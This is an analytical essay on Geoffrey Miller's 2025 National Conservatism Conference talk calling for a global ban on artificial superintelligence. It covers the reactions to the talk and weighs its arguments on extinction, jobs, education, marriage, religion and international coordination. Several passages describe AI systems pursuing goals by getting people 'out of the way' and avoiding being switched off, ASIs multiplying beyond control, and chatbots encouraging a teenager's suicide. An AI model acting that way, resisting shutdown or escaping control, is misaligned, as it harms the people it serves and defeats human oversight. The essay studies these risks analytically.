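# Geoffrey Miller's 2025 National Conservatism Conference talk on artificial superintelligence

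## What was the talk, and who was it for?

"Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything" is a 15-minute talk that Geoffrey Miller, an American evolutionary psychologist, gave in Washington on 2 September 2025, the first day of the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon). He told an audience on the political right that machines far more intelligent than people would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He called for a global ban on building them and wanted conservatives to treat anyone who tries as a moral outcast. Nine days later he published the text on two internet forums whose readers had worried about such machines for years and, by his account, mostly lean left.

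Miller objects to two kinds of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as he uses the term, can do any cognitive or behavioural task that a smart human can. This includes manual work, since he expects such a system to learn to control a human-shaped robot. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be vastly smarter than all humans together. He does not object to narrow AI, which is built for a single domain such as driving or matchmaking, and he advises Keeper, a company that uses it to match people who want marriage and children. In this debate, p(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Miller put his at "well over 50%" in the talk, but the podcaster Liron Shapira reported it as 50% in *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*.

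### The speaker

Miller is an associate professor at the University of New Mexico. He made his name with *The Mating Mind* (2000), in which he argued that art, language and morality evolved partly because they helped people attract mates. He had worked on AI before that. In 1989 he published a paper with Peter Todd and Shailesh Hegde on designing neural networks with genetic algorithms, programs that generate many candidate designs, keep the better ones and breed new candidates from them. A publication list at CUHK-Shenzhen, a Chinese university, also includes his 1995 paper with Dave Cliff on measuring progress when simulated creatures evolve against one another. His 2025 university CV still lists evolutionary robotics.

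So he had grounds for telling NatCon that he had followed AI closely for 35 years. This does not make him an expert on current systems, because the neural networks of 1989 were tiny compared with a modern language model, and he spent most of the decades in between studying human courtship and signalling. Like most speakers on extinction, he relied on other people's research for what he told the audience about it.

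He has also spent years in the rationalist and effective altruism (EA) communities, which did much to make AI extinction risk a subject of study. Rationalists gather around the forum LessWrong, where much of the early thinking on that risk took place. EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good, and AI risk is among its main causes. Miller's EA Forum profile lists a steady run of posts from January 2023, most of them about AI. He asked for game theory on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want) and proposed learning about alignment from the way genes shape animal brains. In May 2023 he argued that a moral backlash would probably slow AGI development. He had therefore presented the main strategy of the NatCon talk to effective altruists more than two years earlier.

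Miller did not mention the forums in his NatCon talk. He introduced himself as "a conservative, a patriot, and a parent", joked that academia still had four or five such people, and mentioned two toddlers who could face dangerous ASIs by the time they finish high school. He mentioned rationalists once, in a list of people for whom he said ASI will be "the new prophet, savior, and god". He also spoke of "our faith", though elsewhere he describes himself as an agnostic who was an atheist for several decades.

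### The conference and its quarrel over technology

National conservatives put nation, religion, family and borders ahead of free markets and global institutions. Their conference, which began in 2019, is a project of the Edmund Burke Foundation, a think tank founded by the Israeli political theorist Yoram Hazony. AP's *National conservatism asserts its dominance in Trump's Washington* traced the movement's rise from what many Republicans once saw as the fringe. JD Vance gave the keynote in 2021 while running for the Senate, and by 2025 he was vice president.

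The 2025 meeting, NatCon 5, ran from 2 to 4 September at the Westin Hotel in Washington. Organisers counted 1,253 registrations, up from 688 four years earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *NatCon 2025 boasts record-breaking registrations in first conference following Trump's second victory* (2025). The speakers included Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, and Russell Vought, the White House budget director. "Our friends are in power," Hazony told the audience on the first day.

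Miller spoke to only part of that crowd, because his panel, "AI and the American Soul", ran at the same time as one on Islamism and another on the president's fights with the courts. *NatCon Day 1* (DeSanto, 2025), a report for a student journal at the University of Michigan, gives the full programme and then describes the panel on the courts, which DeSanto and his colleagues had chosen. The journalist Amber Duke chaired Miller's session. The other speakers were Wynton Hall of the news site Breitbart, the classicist Spencer Klavan, and Jeffrey Tucker, founder of the Brownstone Institute, a think tank that grew out of opposition to Covid lockdowns.

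AI was a contentious subject on the right that year. During the 2024 campaign, a number of technology founders and investors had allied with Donald Trump. This "tech right" wants AI built quickly, and it overlaps with the accelerationists (e/acc), who reject most restraints on AI development. The populists in Trump's MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement had spent years accusing the same industry of silencing conservatives. In May 2025, Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* described the movement's leaders championing American dominance in AI while warning that AI could wipe out millions of jobs. An open fight followed over a moratorium on state AI laws in Trump's budget bill. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* listed Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene among the moratorium's opponents, along with Bernie Sanders and union leaders.

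According to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025), earlier NatCons' arguments about technology were mainly about censorship, economic concentration and the effect on American culture. In 2025, AI itself became a leading topic. In the conference's first speech, Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute attacked transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.

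Reporters differed on how one-sided the mood at the conference was. Tina Nguyen, who covered it for the technology site The Verge, reported in *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* that nearly half the panels were explicitly about technology and nearly every speaker distrusted the industry. Fred Bauer, writing in UnHerd (2025), saw something closer to a contest between "dynamists", who want technology to rebuild American industry and compete with China, and "preservationists", who fear that it will erode human dignity and hand power to technocrats. Neither reporter polled the attendees, but many prominent people were on the critical side, and Nguyen found only a couple of people willing to speak up for AI.

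Not all of those critics wanted what Miller wanted. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri spoke on the last day, a few hours before Trump hosted the heads of the big technology companies at the White House, and WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* emphasized the timing. The Daily Signal quoted Hawley as wanting AI to "empower Americans", a goal that assumes AI will exist. In the extracts in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *ICYMI* (2025), he warned that AI would put millions out of work and entrench the people who are already most powerful. He also discussed chatbots that had held sensual conversations with children or encouraged a teenager's suicide, and called for technical standards and perhaps age checks. He did not mention human extinction or a ban in those extracts.

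Bannon, in his closing remarks, granted that AI could have "tremendous upsides" before calling it a bottomless pit whose downside nobody understands. He objected largely to the people building AI in Silicon Valley making decisions for Americans, and he doubted that they were even loyal to the United States. Nguyen reported that the crowd applauded. Bannon also demanded an immediate "hard decouple" from China, which is hard to reconcile with Miller's plan, since that plan needs Beijing to join in a ban.

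### The exchange with Shyam Sankar

A few hours after his own panel, Miller spoke from the audience at a session called "The Need for Heroism". One of the speakers, Shyam Sankar, is chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments and companies. Sankar had just argued that technology founders were as heroic as the Founding Fathers. Miller told him that the AI industry shared "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism". He said its people were by and large "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists" who explicitly want mass unemployment and plan for communism through a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. He also said they regard humanity as a "bootloader" for ASI, a reference to the small program that starts up a computer and then hands over control.

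Nguyen described Miller as "berating" Sankar, and found Sankar calm. Sankar conceded that the secular culture of Silicon Valley had filled "the God-shaped hole in their heart" with a belief in AGI. Miller had used the same image in his own talk that day. But Sankar denied that the rest of Miller's charge followed. He said that the genie was out of the bottle, and that this "doesn't imply a transhumanist future". He saw AI as a uniquely American phenomenon, a tool for enterprising people that could spread American values.

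Sankar made the case at more length in an opinion piece that Fox News (2026) featured in its newsletter of 6 February. He argued that utopians and doomers both forget human agency. AI cannot "snap its fingers and eliminate jobs", he wrote, but people will use it to cut jobs or to create them. He had met an intensive care nurse who used AI to get more time at the bedside, and manufacturers who had used it to add a third shift. He said workers who produce more with AI should get higher pay and a share of the enterprise. He also urged the country to move quickly, because manufacturing productivity grows by 6% a year in China and by 0.4% in the United States, and he argued that a country that does not invest in AI and automation will lose.

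Sankar's argument is a reasonable answer to many fears about AI as a workplace tool, though a nurse and a few factories are weak evidence for his claim that AI can make workers 50 times more productive, and Palantir profits if readers believe it. The argument doesn't address Miller's main worry, because it assumes a worker is using the AI, and AGI as Miller defines it doesn't need one. Miller overreached in the other direction. Some AI executives do predict heavy job losses, and Hawley quoted one who thought half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, but predicting unemployment doesn't mean they want it.

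### From the hotel to the forums

Most people outside the hall first learned of the talk from The Verge. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, reposted the opening of Nguyen's article in a post dated 6 September. According to the article, Miller had called on populists to wage "a literal holy war" against AI developers. The phrase is Nguyen's; she did not put it in quotation marks, and it does not appear in the text Miller published. The words she did quote, including "betrayers of our species" and "apostates to our faith", do appear there, but Miller applied them to developers of ASI, a narrower group than AI developers in general. The closest quotation to "holy war" in her article comes from a critic, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House. He worried about people on the right whose real aim was "a sort of religious war against technology and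 technologists".

Still, Nguyen took the religious tone from Miller, who called ASI a false god and wanted conservatives to label it evil. But the word "literal" is misleading, because Miller proposed regulation, treaties and social ostracism.

The Financial Times also covered the dispute, in an article that Ars Technica republished. Its headline, "Maga vs AI: Donald Trump's Big Tech courtship risks a backlash", focused on the president's coalition, and the subheading referred to populist alarm at Silicon Valley's influence in the White House. In this framing, Miller was part of a larger political problem for Trump.

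On 8 September a forum user called Remmelt posted excerpts from The Verge's article on LessWrong under the article's own headline, *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (Remmelt, 2025, as shown in a podcast listing). He also posted them on the EA Forum, where readers took little notice. On LessWrong an argument broke out, and Miller complained that people were judging a talk they had neither read nor seen. His complaint was fair, since the text had not yet been published. On 11 September he posted the full text on both forums; the LessWrong version is Miller (2025), *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*. The conference's YouTube channel released the video later.

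Miller wrote in his introduction to the text that he went to the conference because stopping reckless AI development should be "a human issue, not a partisan issue". Most people in AI safety advocacy lean left, he wrote, and they had neglected possible allies on the right even while Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Accelerationists, meanwhile, already had friends in the White House such as David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI. Miller thought the talk had been "pretty successful", citing the questions he got, the interest from conservative media, and an interview with Joe Allen of Bannon's programme *War Room*, though these are evidence of interest more than of agreement.

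Miller wrote that he had tried to meet his listeners "where they are". He knew from experience that many people are oddly unconcerned when he brings up extinction, so he discussed it first and spent the rest of the talk on what ASI would do to a society that survived.

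## Why does Miller think superintelligence would ruin what conservatives value?

Miller argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would ruin what conservatives value whether or not people can control it. If they build an ASI they can't control, it kills everyone. Even if they keep control and the AI industry gets the future it hopes for, ASI ruins education, work, marriage and religion. Miller thinks extinction is the worst of these five harms, but he spent most of his time on the other four. This helps his argument, because someone who finds extinction absurd still has to answer the second case.

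But Miller doesn't always assume that people stay in control. He says ASIs in education would teach whatever the companies want taught, but he describes ASIs in the workforce as alien invaders who multiply from a few to billions inside American data centres. If companies control the ASIs, the companies decide how many copies to run. If the ASIs multiply on their own, people have lost control, and Miller is again arguing about extinction.

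### Survival

Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line. Training a neural network on more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) produces over a trillion connection weights, numbers that Miller compared to synapses in a brain. He said that reading them aloud would take 130,000 years, and concluded that nobody knows how these systems really work or how to align them with human interests. An ASI that people can't understand, predict or control could exterminate them.

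Miller asked "So what?" and went on to list who is worried, without explaining why a machine that people don't understand would want to kill them. Being hard to understand doesn't make something dangerous, since nobody can read a dog's synapses either. AI safety researchers argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch you off, so a very capable system with slightly wrong goals would have a reason to get people out of the way. Leaving this out is understandable in a 15-minute talk, but it means Miller's argument rests on testimony, so it matters whether he reported that testimony correctly.

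Miller was mostly right about the company leaders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and Dario Amodei of Anthropic putting the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Miller's "every single CEO of a major AI company" is too broad, since he named four and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was not one of them. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for slower development by September 2026.

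His account of everyone else in the field is much less accurate. He said almost everyone in AI understands that developing ASI would be Russian roulette, and they are "just arguing about whether there would be one round, or five rounds" in the six chambers, which would mean a 17% or an 83% chance of death. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports. At least half of them, then, put the risk at 5% or lower, well below Miller's lower figure. The mean is close to that figure because some researchers gave much higher answers.

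Miller also said that most AI safety experts put p(doom) at 20% or more, and this claim is better supported. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. However, people who think the risk is high are more likely to enter the field.

More recent surveys of AI researchers asked different questions. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI, and existential threat was not their main concern. That is compatible with the 2023 figures, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something more likely. But *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle,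 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

Some insiders have given estimates well inside Miller's range. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows development. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. These people chose to speak up, and researchers who think the risk is 1% rarely make the news. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus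 put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 of those 5 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

Miller said that about a quarter of people think ASI could cause extinction this century, a figure that now looks too low. In a September 2026 Politico poll reported by The Express Tribune, 17% of American adults thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and another 26% called it moderate. The poll question set no time limit, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 60% saw at least a moderate risk, so Miller may not have needed to move on quickly from extinction to keep a conservative audience.

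One LessWrong commenter applied the revolver image to nuclear war. If the chance of nuclear war since 1960 was 75% and people got lucky, the commenter argued, then humanity already plays Russian roulette every century, and ASI might be a way to stop. But the 75% is a supposition, most nuclear wars would leave survivors, and the argument only works if ASI removes more danger than it adds.

### "The more you know about AI, the higher your p(doom)"

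Miller offered this as a general rule. On the EA Forum, a reader called Arepo, who was glad Miller had given the talk but is somewhat sceptical of AI extinction risk, asked for the evidence. Arepo wrote that Google and Meta have large divisions building AI, and that the people in them probably know more about it on average than those who warn about doom. Arepo argued that if everyone who understood AI became convinced it would kill us all, AI wouldn't be progressing.

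Miller narrowed his claim, writing that perhaps he should have linked a high p(doom) to knowledge of AI's risks and safety research rather than to knowledge of AI in general. He argued that most people in the world know nothing about those risks and have a p(doom) of zero, and that developers have strong reasons to avoid learning about them because the knowledge would threaten their salaries and peace of mind.

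Arepo agreed that someone who has never thought about the subject can only become more worried, but argued that someone who already knows the arguments won't necessarily grow more worried with further study. Fear may also lead people to read more about AI safety, rather than the reading making them afraid. Arepo added that safety organisations have budgets and biases of their own, and doubted that anyone building advanced AI could have missed arguments that have been public for decades.

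There is some evidence on that last point, and it favours Miller. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites this as a partial explanation of why experts disagree. The survey doesn't settle which way the causation runs. To find out, someone would have to teach the arguments to a random group of machine learning researchers and compare that group with colleagues who hadn't been taught them.

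Arepo's inference from the behaviour of AI companies also looks weaker than it did in 2025. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of those companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. So people can believe the work is dangerous and keep doing it. But the statement doesn't mention extinction or give a probability, and it also says AI could help create a dramatically better future. Miller's original rule remains unproven, and the 2023 survey counts against it, since AI researchers know far more about AI than the public does and half of them put the risk at 5% or less.

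### Education

Miller's first complaint about education is that students already use AI to cheat every day. He said term papers and online quizzes therefore no longer measure what anyone has learned, and he has gone back to pencil-and-paper tests in the classroom. He concluded that the main result of AI in higher education so far is that students avoid learning. He gave no figures for this and didn't mention students who use chatbots to understand something. His return to paper tests also suggests that universities can still test students, though less conveniently.

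Miller's 2023 interview with Art Keller, a writer who had worked in national security, included a better argument. In *Professor Geoffrey Miller, Part II*, Keller described a distinction drawn by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute. A driver who uses a book of street maps for a year learns the city, while one who follows a phone's directions for a year is lost without the phone. If AI is like the phone, even an honest student may learn very little. But it could be like the map book if an AI tutor made pupils attempt a problem before helping them.

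His second complaint is about the future of education. He granted that ASIs could make great personal tutors, able to explain anything with the best mix of words, videos and games. But the companies would choose the tutors' values, and he expects those to be the secular, globalist and transhumanist values of the San Francisco Bay Area. He said the industry would then have "total educational and ideological control over future generations".

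The word "total" is hard to defend because it requires that a few like-minded companies supply every tutor and that no parent, school or state can choose a different one. AI companies don't all share an outlook (Musk owns one of them), and a church school could retrain a model that anyone can download. The underlying fear is more reasonable. Miller told Keller that AI would be the most powerful propaganda tool ever developed and that the industry would use it for its own ends, probably within five or ten years. An AI tutor or propagandist could influence a ten-year-old without being superintelligent, so this worry applies to systems well short of ASI.

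### Work

This is the most tightly built of the five arguments:

1. AGI can, by definition, do any mental or physical task at least as well as a smart human, at a competitive cost.
2. Economic growth will create new jobs, but ASIs will learn those jobs faster than people can retrain.
3. So machines will take the new jobs as well as the old ones, and within a few decades every human will be permanently unemployed.
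4. Everyone will then live on state payments that depend on taxes from the AI companies, and nobody can be sure the companies will keep paying.

Miller used the first two steps against economists who point out that earlier technologies created more jobs than they destroyed. He has a point that this record is little comfort if AGI arrives, because earlier machines left people other skills to move into, and AGI as he defines it would leave none. But his definition doesn't establish whether or when AGI will arrive.

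People sometimes pay for a task because a human does it, so "every human" is too strong. Keller raised this point about art, and Miller partly agreed, saying that collectors buy paintings partly because they love the artists, but also as investments. The same goes for sport and for much of what a priest does. But these jobs would not employ a whole nation. In 2023 Miller still imagined people keeping the physical work that robots do badly, such as plumbing and mowing grass, and said this would leave them with the self-image of a medieval serf. By the time of the talk, he expected humanoid robots to take bricklaying too.

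Miller put the cost of supporting everyone at $20 trillion a year, around two-thirds of what the American economy produced in 2025. The total comes to about $59,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans, or $235,000 for a family of four. So Miller is describing a very generous welfare state, and an economy full of ASIs might well be large enough to fund it.

Miller worries about how long the payments would last. He talked about AI executives who promise to pay "happily", as if the money were a favour, but taxes are normally compulsory. The payments would be at risk only if the companies had become too strong for the government to tax. That could happen if the state came to rely on a handful of companies for revenue instead of on workers' wages, because it would then have to please those companies and would have less reason to keep workers content. Miller didn't make this case, and it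 is the part of his argument that needs the most work. He also didn't consider public ownership. Conti (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, noted that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders had both endorsed plans to nationalise part of the AI companies.

Public ownership would not preserve what Miller called "the dignity of human work". He said husbands would no longer be breadwinners and every child would become, economically, a ward of the state. He had told Keller that mass unemployment would also deprive people of self-esteem and meaning and make them less attractive to one another, and that ambitious people with no careers would become activists or rebels. The experience of retired people and heirs, who often live well without jobs, may be a poor guide to mass unemployment because they live in a society where most other adults work.

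The 2026 evidence concerns what AI can do and what people fear more than jobs already lost. On 6 October OpenAI published an announcement about AI progress in mathematics, together with a collection of manuscripts. Research mathematics is far from routine work, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, which cites the announcement, refers to fears within the profession. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that 64% of Americans held that view and about eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority, but a poll can't show that AI has raised unemployment. Miller's claim that every AI chief executive knows permanent unemployment is coming, and says so, is now out of date. By July 2026, Conti wrote, industry leaders had softened their language and were disavowing the goal of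 making human workers obsolete, though their companies were still officially trying to build AGI.

### Marriage

Miller, who studies mate choice, argued that the big AI companies want users to have their most intimate relationships with AIs, and are making AI girlfriends and boyfriends ever more charming and addictive. He said an ASI partner would know everything, display every human emotion and never require monogamy. Once enough young people had tried one, he said, "no mere human would seem worthy of romantic attraction", and marriage and family life would end.

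Kaj Sotala, a long-standing LessWrong writer, replied that the claim about the companies didn't "really even feel true". He accepted that the companion feature in Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's xAI, was "undeniably sketchy", but otherwise he saw companies doing the opposite. They train ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to refuse sexual role-play, and he recalled seeing Claude remind a user that it was a chatbot and shouldn't play the part of a loved one. When OpenAI made GPT-5 less flattering and less emotional than GPT-4o, the company seemed surprised by how attached some users had become to the older model. Sotala thought Miller was drawing on conservatives' worst stereotypes of liberals instead of telling them that even liberals were worried about chatbots and relationships.

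Another commenter pointed to Meta, where Zuckerberg was promoting AI companions. Sotala hadn't been counting Meta as a major AI company and conceded that he probably should. Zuckerberg says that AI friends would supplement human ones, but Sotala doubted this because Meta promotes AI-generated content over content made by people. He concluded that Miller's description "kinda applies to" two big companies.

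Sotala was right about motives, but his GPT-4o example supports Miller's argument. If people fell for a chatbot whose makers never meant it as a partner, then the danger to marriage doesn't depend on what the makers want. In 2026 Conti similarly argued that ordinary commercial chatbots are already unsettling people's psychology and the social fabric because they imitate human personality and emotion.

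Miller offered no evidence that attachment to machines would lead to the end of marriage. People partly want to be chosen by a partner who could have said no, and a machine that accepts every customer can't give them that, even if it is very good company. A commenter suggested a different mechanism, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*. If ASIs can do everything people now do for each other, couples lose most of their ways of helping each other and showing love. Today's chatbots can do far less than that, so this mechanism does require ASI.

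### Religion

Miller said that most American AI developers are liberal atheists with "a god-shaped hole in their souls". In his account, they fill it with faith in a coming Singularity, when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, and they talk of summoning a "sand-god", since silicon chips are made from sand. He argued that an ASI might seem to know everything and be everywhere, but it would offer no real love, mercy or salvation. It might also demand that people worship nothing else.

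Even if all of this is true of the developers, it doesn't explain how ASI would ruin the religion of people who already have one. Believers would have to abandon their God for the machine, or the machine would have to forbid them to worship. The first is more plausible if AI tutors have already raised the children, so the argument about religion depends heavily on the one about education. The second belongs to the scenario in which people lose control of ASI. The claim about Silicon Valley's substitute faith concerns people alive now and could be accurate even if nobody ever builds an ASI.

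Miller also cited Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI poses "new challenges for the defense of human dignity, justice, and labor". Leo said this to the cardinals in May 2025, two days after his election, comparing AI with the industrial revolution that Leo XIII had addressed. The remark supports Miller's case about work better than his case about false gods. In November 2025 Leo told AI developers gathered in Rome that technological innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation and that their design choices carry moral weight, which is a much more favorable view of their work than calling it evil.

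### The benefits

The talk mentions benefits mostly as temptations, such as a brilliant tutor or a perfect lover. It doesn't mention medicine, which is probably the strongest reason to want ASI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers a September 2026 poll, reports that Americans are optimistic about AI's contribution to science and want to slow AI development but not stop it. *The costs of caution*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that anyone who thinks people could cure cancer by 2200 should expect a good chance of a cure within years of AI that can do the research humans do. On that view, each year of delay leads to more deaths.

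Miller answered this kind of argument in a March 2026 EA Forum post, *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*. He gave two reasons. Language models learned from billions of examples of language, and no comparable dataset exists for the human body's chemistry. Developers could also improve those models quickly because people could judge the output at a glance, whereas finding out whether a drug slows ageing takes years or decades. He wrote that spending the industry's money directly on longevity research would raise that field's funding at least a hundredfold and probably get results sooner.

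One commenter thought an ASI could get around both problems by running trillions of experiments on tiny tissue samples, studying zebrafish that develop cancer within weeks, and trying repairs on bodies donated to science. Miller called this "assumption on top of assumption". Another reader, Dylan, said that most people define ASI as something that has such abilities or could soon develop them. Dylan granted that slow experiments might delay cures, but by a decade at most, and expected China to collect the medical data even if Americans refused. Miller estimated that scientists have perhaps 0.01% of the data they would need, and said that letting an ASI gather the rest without restrictions would lead to a "body horror dystopia". A third commenter agreed with Miller, arguing that curing death is vastly harder than doing well in a mathematics olympiad.

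Miller is right about clinical trials, since intelligence doesn't shorten a ten-year study. But the same reasoning counts against parts of his talk. Robots that lay bricks or perform brain surgery also need data about the physical world, which companies can't download from the internet as they did text. Robots get feedback in seconds, so the obstacle is smaller than it is for ageing research, but it should make him less sure that every manual job will disappear within a few decades.

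Even the commenter who argued hardest for quick cures thought development should pause at AGI because ASI would be dangerous, though he thought an aligned ASI could plausibly cure ageing fast.

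## Could a global ban and moral stigma stop superintelligence?

Miller told NatCon that governments should shut down ASI development everywhere, "with extreme prejudice, right now". He wanted strict regulations and treaties that governments would enforce aggressively, and a worldwide campaign to label ASI as evil and ostracise anyone who tries to build it. He didn't say who would inspect the data centres, what would happen to a country that refused to sign, or what would count as ASI development. The lack of a definition is a serious gap, because companies get closer to ASI by gradually improving general-purpose models. A ban would have to stop them before the dangerous system exists, and people will disagree about when.

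### The race with China

Miller rejected the objection that if America stops, China will build ASI instead. He argued that both countries are "racing off a cliff" rather than towards a prize. Once both realise this, he said, they "can easily coordinate" on stopping, and neither would be tempted to cheat because both would understand that secretly building an ASI would be suicide for civilisation.

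A simple model illustrates what must be true for this argument to hold. A world in which nobody builds ASI scores 0. A country that builds one has a probability p of losing control of it, and it gains W if it keeps control and loses L if it doesn't. Its expected gain is (1 − p)W − pL. Building is tempting when this is positive, which happens when p is below W/(W + L). That threshold is 50% if losing control is as bad as keeping it is good, and about 9% if losing control is ten times as bad.

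Miller puts the risk well above 50%, so he would be tempted to cheat only if he thought the benefit of a controlled ASI was greater than the harm of extinction. But the risk will deter other potential cheaters only if their estimates are close to his. For each level of risk, the table shows how bad losing control must be, relative to how good success would be, to remove the temptation.

| Chance of losing control | Whose figure | L must be at least |
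|---|---|---|
| 5% | Median AI researcher, 2023 survey | 19 times W |
| 17% | One round in Miller's revolver | 5 times W |
| 25% | Median AI safety leader, February 2026 | 3 times W |
| 50% | Miller's estimate is above this | equal to W |

The two survey figures include futures in which nobody builds ASI, so the same people would probably give a higher risk if they assumed somebody would build it. Even at 5%, a government should refuse to build ASI if it thinks the harm of human extinction is more than 19 times the benefit of winning. Plenty of people would readily accept that ratio, but it is less clear that governments would. The nuclear powers have lived with some chance of annihilation for decades because they valued what the weapons gave them.

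Miller expects even a controlled ASI to ruin education, work, marriage and religion. If he is right, W is zero or negative, and no risk is low enough to make building ASI worthwhile. He then only has to persuade people that success would leave them worse off, not that ASI will probably kill us all. His later post disputing that ASI would quickly cure all diseases supports this argument, since cures are probably the largest benefit that other people count in W.

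But the American and Chinese governments must both agree that building ASI would be bad, and the American one plainly doesn't. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Miller said only that "maybe" Xi Jinping could be persuaded that ASI would ruin what the Chinese love and that the Communist Party would end up surrendering its power to an "ASI-emperor". That might well worry a party that tolerates no rivals, but if the party were confident of keeping control, it might see ASI as the best tool it had ever had for staying in power.

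The word "easily" is also a problem. The model gives a country 0 for staying out, which assumes that its rival stays out too. If Washington becomes convinced that China is building ASI regardless, staying out no longer keeps Americans safe. The Chinese ASI could kill everyone, Americans included, and if China keeps control of it, America has a Chinese ASI to deal with. Suppose that second outcome is as bad for America as winning would be good, L is ten times W, p is 20%, and each country is equally likely to finish first if both race. America then loses 2.8W on average by staying out and 2W by joining, so joining is worse only if the extra haste pushes the risk above 28%. With the same numbers but no rival, America would do better not to build ASI.

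Making W negative doesn't fully solve this. An American who expects any ASI to ruin marriage and work may still prefer one controlled from California to one controlled from Beijing. Miller argued that an American ASI would be terrible, and he also needed to argue that it would be no better than a Chinese one.

I think Miller is right that stopping can be stable, but wrong to treat it as the natural result of both sides understanding the danger. Racing can also be stable, and whether the two sides stop or race depends on what each believes the other is doing.

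### Checking that nobody cheats

If countries don't trust each other to obey a ban, it needs inspection. A reader of Miller's 2023 essay on a moral backlash against AI noted that AI research is easier to do in private than nuclear or genetic research, which needs controlled materials, human subjects or a high-security laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* addresses this problem with a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and limit the scale of training. Large numbers of chips are hard to hide but easier to rent, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. Inspectors would have to track the use of chips as well as their sale, and this would become harder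 if someone discovered how to train powerful models with much less computing power.

There are also more than two players. Each government, and each company that can escape its government's control, makes its own estimate of the danger, and it takes only one optimist to go ahead and build. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Remmelt, the forum user who later posted the excerpts from The Verge, argued in a comment on the 2023 essay that AI companies had already acted this way, relying on their own optimistic assessments while many other communities thought the work was harmful. A ban that relies on nobody being tempted would work only if even the most optimistic government or company were persuaded.

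The LessWrong commenter who compared the risk of nuclear war to Russian roulette was in effect disputing the model's assumption that staying out is worth 0. If the world without ASI is dangerous, staying out is worth less than that. If the danger ASI would remove is as large as W, and L is again ten times W, the threshold for building rises from 9% to 18%. But a country might strike first if it saw its rival about to gain a controlled ASI, so building one could make nuclear war more likely. The commenter also suggested settling other star systems as a way out, which would take much longer than a treaty.

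### What governments had agreed by late 2026

The agreements of autumn 2026 are about building AI safely. None of them stops anyone from building ASI.

In September, Trump and Xi set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The two governments agreed to use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, which is broader than Miller's use of the term. Berkowitz found it unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Miller had told national conservatives that the AI industry was globalist, but the administration they supported was now using the same word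 against the sort of treaty he wanted.

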